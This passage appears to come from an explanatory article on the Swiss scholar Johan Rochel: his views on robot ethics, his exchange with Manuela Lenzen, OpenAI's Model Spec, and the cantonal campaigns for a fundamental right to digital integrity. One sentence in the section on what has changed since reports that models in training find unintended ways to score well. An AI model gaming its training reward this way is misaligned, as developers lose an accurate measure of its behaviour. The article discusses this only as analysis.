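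*Avis d’expert‧e‧s* gives his current affiliations as EPFL's College of Humanities and the law faculty at Fribourg. He has also started teaching future lawyers about AI. The University of Fribourg's *Ethics, AI, and the Law* lists him as teaching an autumn 2025 master's course on how legal practice should change in the digital age.

### *Les robots parmi nous*

Rochel (2022) wrote *Les robots parmi nous* ("Robots among us"), a 160-page guide for people who design or use robots. He discusses robots in industry, care, war and love, and asks what they reveal about being human. He also wrote *Ethics in robotics*, a factsheet for the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences that includes a tool for working through ethical questions. EPFL researcher Francesco Mondada led that project.

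Eight days after the book's publication date, Rochel argued in a broadcast that machines should be kept out of some places. Avis d’expert‧e‧s summarises his view as a preference for human contact there. He could draw on his experience in a Valais group that gives ethical advice to hospitals and homes for the elderly, which he had belonged to since 2018.

A ban is unusual for Rochel, who let immigration offices and patent holders keep their powers but demanded better reasons from them. Non-domination doesn't obviously support a ban. A care home could have a robot that the residents control completely, with a complaints office and a switch on every bed. The robot would dominate nobody, but a resident might still go a week without a conversation. To explain what is wrong with that, Rochel needs another value, such as companionship or dignity.

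Rochel would also have to say which places, or perhaps which tasks, should be free of machines. A robot that lifts patients out of bed could give a nurse more time to talk to them, and a care home that banned all machines would lose that time. But if the management employed fewer nurses because of the robot, residents would lose the contact that Rochel wants to protect. It seems better to protect time with staff directly than to keep machines out of a building.

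### Can a robot learn morality?

Some time after the book, the Swiss research magazine Horizons asked Rochel and the German science journalist Manuela Lenzen whether robots can be taught morality. Rochel said yes and Lenzen said no, though they understood the question slightly differently.

Rochel claims that designers make ethical decisions whether or not they mean to. A robot that moves among people will follow some rules about how to treat them, and if nobody discusses these rules, the programmers set them by default. He divides the work into three parts. First, somebody must choose a general approach, such as whether the robot should act on consequences or duties. Then people must agree on the rules and on a method for making decisions. Finally, engineers must make sure that the robot can follow the rules. The aim is behaviour that people can explain and predict from documented choices.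 This modest aim doesn't require the robot to understand anything, because a hospital delivery robot that always gives way to stretchers is better than one that doesn't, regardless of how it works internally.

Lenzen replies that morality is too complex to fit into rules, as Isaac Asimov kept finding in his stories about robots that obey a few simple laws. She doesn't think learning from data solves this, because an algorithm can learn that killing time is fine and killing people is not without understanding what either means. She compares it to the gods who granted King Midas's wish that everything he touched turn to gold, even though this included his food. Human supervision and retraining help, but in her view they are a weak substitute for a moral compass. Her best argument is that if a robot sounds moral, people will trust it in situations it can't handle, and artificial morality could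 then do more harm than having none.

In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, the philosopher James Moor distinguishes machines with safe behaviour built in, machines that can weigh ethical considerations themselves, and full moral agents, which have consciousness and free will as people do. Rochel's case does not require full moral agents. Lenzen is right that giving a robot good rules does not make it one, but this alone is no reason to leave the rules out.

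Rochel's position is most open to criticism in his own example of robots in war. He wants them to respect the law of war as an absolute minimum, but admits that agreeing on this doesn't guarantee it is technically feasible. The law forbids attacks on soldiers who are surrendering. To obey it, a robot might have to distinguish a soldier putting down his rifle from one changing his grip, in smoke and within a second. A delivery robot can stop and wait when its sensor data are unclear, but a weapon may have no such safe default. An army could also be persuaded to use the weapon because its makers claim it follows the law.

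### What has changed since

AI has improved a great deal since this exchange, and part of Lenzen's argument is now out of date. Current language models rarely misunderstand a phrase like "killing time", and their answers to moral questions are often no longer banal. The Midas problem remains in another form, since models in training still find ways to score well that their developers never intended.

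AI companies have also begun to publish the behaviour they want from their models, which is close to what Rochel asked for. In May 2024 OpenAI first published its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave and whose instructions take priority when they conflict. Anybody can read and criticise these choices, but OpenAI made them and can revise them without the consent of the people who use its models or live with the results. The document sets out only the behaviour OpenAI wants, so the third of Rochel's tasks, making the machine comply, remains.

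OpenAI's Model Spec combines firm rules with broader principles and defaults. Lenzen thought that rules would not cover every case, and saw this as a reason to keep machines away from moral decisions. Where OpenAI's rules don't cover a case, the model has to apply the principles itself. This is also a problem for Rochel, who wanted predictable behaviour, because it is harder to predict how a model will apply a broad principle than a rule.

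It isn't clear what he makes of these changes. Avis d'expert‧e‧s lists an interview of 26 November 2025 that presents him as a researcher in innovation law and ethics, but the entry contains little more than this title. In the engine-room paper, the EPFL interview and the exchange with Lenzen, he doesn't discuss whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe for humanity. He comes closest when he talks about weapons. His idea of freedom would still apply to the question. On Pettit's view, a company that could expose everyone to such a risk without having to answer to them would dominate them even if the catastrophe never happened.

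## Digital integrity as a fundamental right

Digital integrity is a proposed fundamental right that would extend the protection of the person to their digital life. The Swiss constitution already guarantees physical and mental integrity, and supporters of the proposal want to add digital integrity. Rochel was working on this right at about the same time as the engine-room paper. In that paper, the people whom software affects have to rely on conscientious engineers, whereas they could invoke a fundamental right.

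Swissinfo's *How Swiss federalism is helping the rise of a new digital right* credits the idea of a right to digital integrity to Alexis Roussel, a former president of the Swiss Pirate Party. Rochel gave it one of its first academic treatments. He wrote a chapter for Guillaume and Mahon's *Le droit à l'intégrité numérique* (2021), which grew out of a conference at Neuchâtel in February 2020. In the longer *Connecting the Dots*, Rochel (2021) found virtually no earlier academic work on digital integrity as a human right.

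Roussel and Rochel disagree about what needs protecting. Roussel thinks of personal data as parts of the person, rather like organs, so nobody could sell them or sign them away. Rochel thinks this way of talking suggests a second, digital self that doesn't exist. If classmates bully a girl in a group chat, they harm the girl herself, not a digital version of her. For Rochel, digital integrity protects people's capacity to act freely when they use digital technology and when others use it on them.

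### What the right would protect

In a summary for the LexTech Institute, a research centre at Neuchâtel, Rochel first discusses access. People need an internet connection and the skills to use it, and some also need a particular platform. If Uber excludes a self-employed driver, he may lose most of his income, and Rochel thinks this puts his digital integrity at stake.

People online need protection from surveillance, harassment and the theft of their digital identity, but technology can also affect people who aren't using it. Rochel compares a policeman who watches a street through binoculars with a camera that recognises faces. Both threaten the freedom of passers-by, but the police can also store the camera's pictures, match them against a database and let a match set off an alarm or block someone's account. In his view, a right to digital integrity should draw attention to these additional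 dangers, which a general rule against surveillance might miss.

### Linking dignity, freedom and privacy

Rochel suggests that a constitution could list digital integrity as a separate right, or that courts could use it as a principle for interpreting existing rights. He does not insist on listing it in the constitution. Swiss courts developed a right to control one's personal data although the constitution doesn't mention it in those words, and he thinks digital integrity could develop the same way.

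The main function of a right to digital integrity would be to make existing protections consistent. Human dignity is the basis of the other rights, but it is so general that a judge can hardly apply it to an app. Rights over personal data are more specific, but they mostly concern procedure. They let a person decide whether to share her data, but do little to distinguish good uses of it from bad ones. Rochel cites the privacy scholar Daniel Solove's complaint that consent can legitimise almost anything a company does with data. Rochel compares digital integrity to a transmission belt between dignity and these rights. Anyone who applied it would first have to say what it means to be free in a digital society, and then interpret the rules on privacy and consent accordingly.

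Suppose a company's shopping app uses two years of orders to work out that one customer, a shift worker, spends most freely at about one in the morning in the week after payday. The app starts sending him offers at that hour. He has accepted the terms, which mention personalised offers. The company stores his data securely, does not sell it and would show him his file if he asked. Assume it has broken no data protection rules. He still spends more than he would like, and he does not know why the offers arrive when they do.

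The man consented, so an official who checks only for consent would close the case. Rochel would want her to ask whether he had real means to identify, understand and control what followed from his consent. He didn't, because no one could learn from the words "personalised offers" that a company would look for the hour at which he is weakest. In *Connecting the Dots*, Rochel also develops a version of the right based on Pettit's idea of non-domination, under which the official would ask whether anything forces the company to take the man's interests into account. A setting that stops the app from timing offers by his habits, without locking him out of the shop, might satisfy both tests.

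The right would need a limit, though. A supermarket that puts chocolate beside the till also steers its customers, and few people would call this an attack on their integrity. Unlike the supermarket, the app's owner uses information about this particular man, without his knowledge. A court would have to decide how much these differences matter, and Rochel's general definition doesn't settle that.

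In this case the interpretive principle would be enough, since the official could apply it to the existing consent requirement. A separate right would matter more to someone in a village without internet access, because data rules don't help people who can't get online.

### Do existing rights already cover this?

In his chapter of Guillaume and Mahon's volume, Pascal Mahon, a constitutional lawyer at Neuchâtel, describes what Swiss law already protects. Article 10 of the federal constitution guarantees physical and mental integrity. Article 13 protects private life and guards against the misuse of personal data. The Federal Supreme Court recognises a right to "informational self-determination", under which people must be able to decide whether others may process information about them, and for what purpose. This right covers harmless as well as sensitive information, and paper as well as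 digital files. The state must also legislate against intrusions by private companies. The shift worker could therefore argue under existing law that he never agreed to this purpose.

Rochel replies that digital integrity covers more than data. It includes access to technology and protection from harassment, which informational self-determination does not mainly address. He adds that the existing right relies mostly on consent, whereas digital integrity would provide a standard of freedom for judging that consent.

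Rochel is right about access. His point about harassment is weaker, because he insists that online bullying harms the victim's body and mind, and Article 10 already protects both. Even the midnight offers might fall under mental integrity, which Swiss courts take to include the ability to assess a situation and decide on that basis. Rochel gave up the simplest argument for a separate right when he rejected the digital self. His reasons mostly support the more modest option, a principle for interpreting existing rights.

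Florence Guillaume, who edited the volume with Mahon, also denies that online profiles have rights of their own, but she still wants a separate right. She argued on the LexTech Institute's blog in 2025 that the digital world has its own dynamics, such as the rapid spread of information and the power of a few large platforms. These are good reasons for stricter law, but they don't show that it has to take the form of a new fundamental right.

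Critics also find the idea vague. Rochel accepts this and calls it an advantage, because authorities and courts would have to work out what they mean by a free person. He points out that physical integrity is vague too. It doesn't determine whether people may sell their organs, but people can use it to debate the question. However, physical integrity also has obvious cases, such as a punch, and courts could reason from these to harder ones, such as a prison that makes inmates cut their hair. Digital integrity has few obvious cases that another right doesn't already cover.

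Bertil Cottier, a media law scholar, worried that the new right could upset the balance between privacy and the press. A reporter who searches thousands of leaked bank records is processing personal data on a large scale without consent. Rochel answers that the state may restrict digital integrity, as it may other fundamental rights, and that courts always have to adjust the balance when technology changes. This is true, but it doesn't help an editor who has to decide whether to publish before a court has ruled.

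### Appel Citoyen and the Valais draft

In March 2018 the voters of Valais voted to replace their 1907 constitution and have an elected assembly write the new one. Rochel had co-founded the political movement Appel Citoyen, as Ramsauer reports, and describes it as non-partisan. He won one of the assembly's 130 seats on its list and joined the commission on fundamental rights. In February 2020 a very large majority of the commission proposed a single sentence that gave every human being the right to their digital integrity.

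The assembly's final draft was longer. It appears as Article 30 in the voting booklet, Canton du Valais' *Votation cantonale du 3 mars 2024* (2024), and would have given everyone a right to digital integrity, in particular to the capacity to interact freely using digital technologies. It also covered open access to the internet without discrimination, and control over one's digital identity. Rochel had listed nearly the same interests in his chapter, so he probably influenced the draft. But it can't be credited to him alone, because the commission had 13 members and the assembly debated the draft in several readings.

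Article 20 came closer to addressing automated decisions. It gave everyone a right to deal with a human being in situations essential to protecting their rights. Someone refused a disability benefit by software, for example, could have insisted on speaking to a person. The article didn't require this person to be able to overturn or explain the decision, which is what Rochel had wanted immigration offices to do. In a footnote to his chapter, he had suggested that digital integrity could itself justify keeping a human in automated decisions.

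In 2021 Rochel thought the new constitution had a good chance of including the right. The assembly adopted its draft by 87 votes to 40 in April 2023, but voters rejected the whole text on 3 March 2024. The official results, Canton du Valais' *Votations cantonales du 3 mars 2024* (2024), show 68.1 percent against. A variant without local voting rights for foreigners also failed, with 57 percent against. According to The Swiss Times' *New cantonal constitution suffers shipwreck in Valais* (2024), no region accepted either version, and almost 85 percent of voters in German-speaking Upper Valais opposed the main one.

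Digital integrity was probably not the reason voters rejected the draft constitution. The booklet describes disputes about assisted dying, inclusion and the right to a healthy environment, but none about Article 30. Opponents in the assembly mainly objected that the text was too dense, cost too much and neglected the German-speaking minority. Voters could only accept or reject the digital article together with some 190 others.

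### Geneva, Neuchâtel and Zurich

In Geneva, 94.2 percent of voters approved digital integrity as a fundamental right on 18 June 2023. Neuchâtel voters approved it in November 2024, also with more than 90 percent in favor.

There is no evidence that Rochel helped write either provision. In *The right to digital integrity as a shield against the hegemony of Big Tech*, Guillaume and Riva (2021) trace the Geneva text to the local branch of the PLR, a centre-right liberal party. The branch launched a popular initiative in September 2020, some months after the Valais commission made its proposal, and then dropped it in favour of a constitutional bill. Swissinfo gives Roussel most of the credit for the movement across the cantons.

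Geneva's constitution now gives everyone the right to safeguard their digital integrity. This includes protection against abusive data processing, security in the digital world, a right to be forgotten and a right to an offline life. Swissinfo describes Neuchâtel's version in similar terms. The right to an offline life means the state may not provide its services only online, so someone without a smartphone can still go to a counter. Rochel had emphasised the freedom to use technology, and these cantons also protect the freedom to do without it. This fits the idea of non-domination rather well, because people who can refuse a system depend less on whoever runs it.

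Neither canton's list, as Swissinfo reports it, mentions decisions made by machines. If a computer rejected a Genevan's application, she would have to argue that the canton had processed her data abusively, and it is unclear whether she would succeed. Alexander Barclay, Geneva's delegate for digital policy, who worked on the text, told Swissinfo that the right would evolve as judges interpret it. He preferred a broad idea to a rigid definition because technology changes fast. Rochel had defended the right's vagueness in much the same way.

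The Pirate Party's initiative in Zurich was more explicit. It included a right "not to be judged by a machine" and a right "not to be tracked, measured, or analysed". These rights are easier to understand than digital integrity, but they are very broad. A speed camera measures drivers, for example, and few people want speed cameras banned. A workable law would have to distinguish measuring people from judging them, and decisions that people can contest, such as a speeding fine, from decisions that nobody will review.

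Zurich's parliamentary committee, the Kommission für Staat und Gemeinden (2025), announced in *Gegenvorschlag zur Volksinitiative «Für ein Grundrecht auf digitale Integrität»* that it unanimously recommended rejecting the initiative, though a majority took up some of the initiative's demands in a counter-proposal. The cantonal parliament agreed on 12 May 2025, and both proposals went to a popular vote on 30 November 2025. The cantonal government, the Regierungsrat des Kantons Zürich (2025), explains in *Kantonale Volksinitiative für ein Grundrecht auf digitale Integrität und Gegenvorschlag des Kantonsrates* that both were general instructions without a finished text. Approving either one would therefore only have started the drafting of an amendment, with the exact rule on machines still undecided.

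A cantonal right also has limited reach because the cantons regulate how their own offices handle data, while federal law governs private companies. Geneva's provision would therefore do little for the shift worker who gets midnight offers. In 2023, the federal parliament rejected a motion to add digital integrity to the national constitution. One opponent, Damien Cottier, called such a right "more symbolic than useful".

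A newer federal proposal, the Internet-Initiative's *Pour la protection des droits fondamentaux et de la démocratie*, published on 3 March 2026, would require the Confederation to pass laws protecting fundamental rights online and to impose duties on communication platforms. Unlike the cantonal provisions, it would put pressure directly on the companies. It would leave the federal parliament to answer Rochel's question of what makes a person free online.
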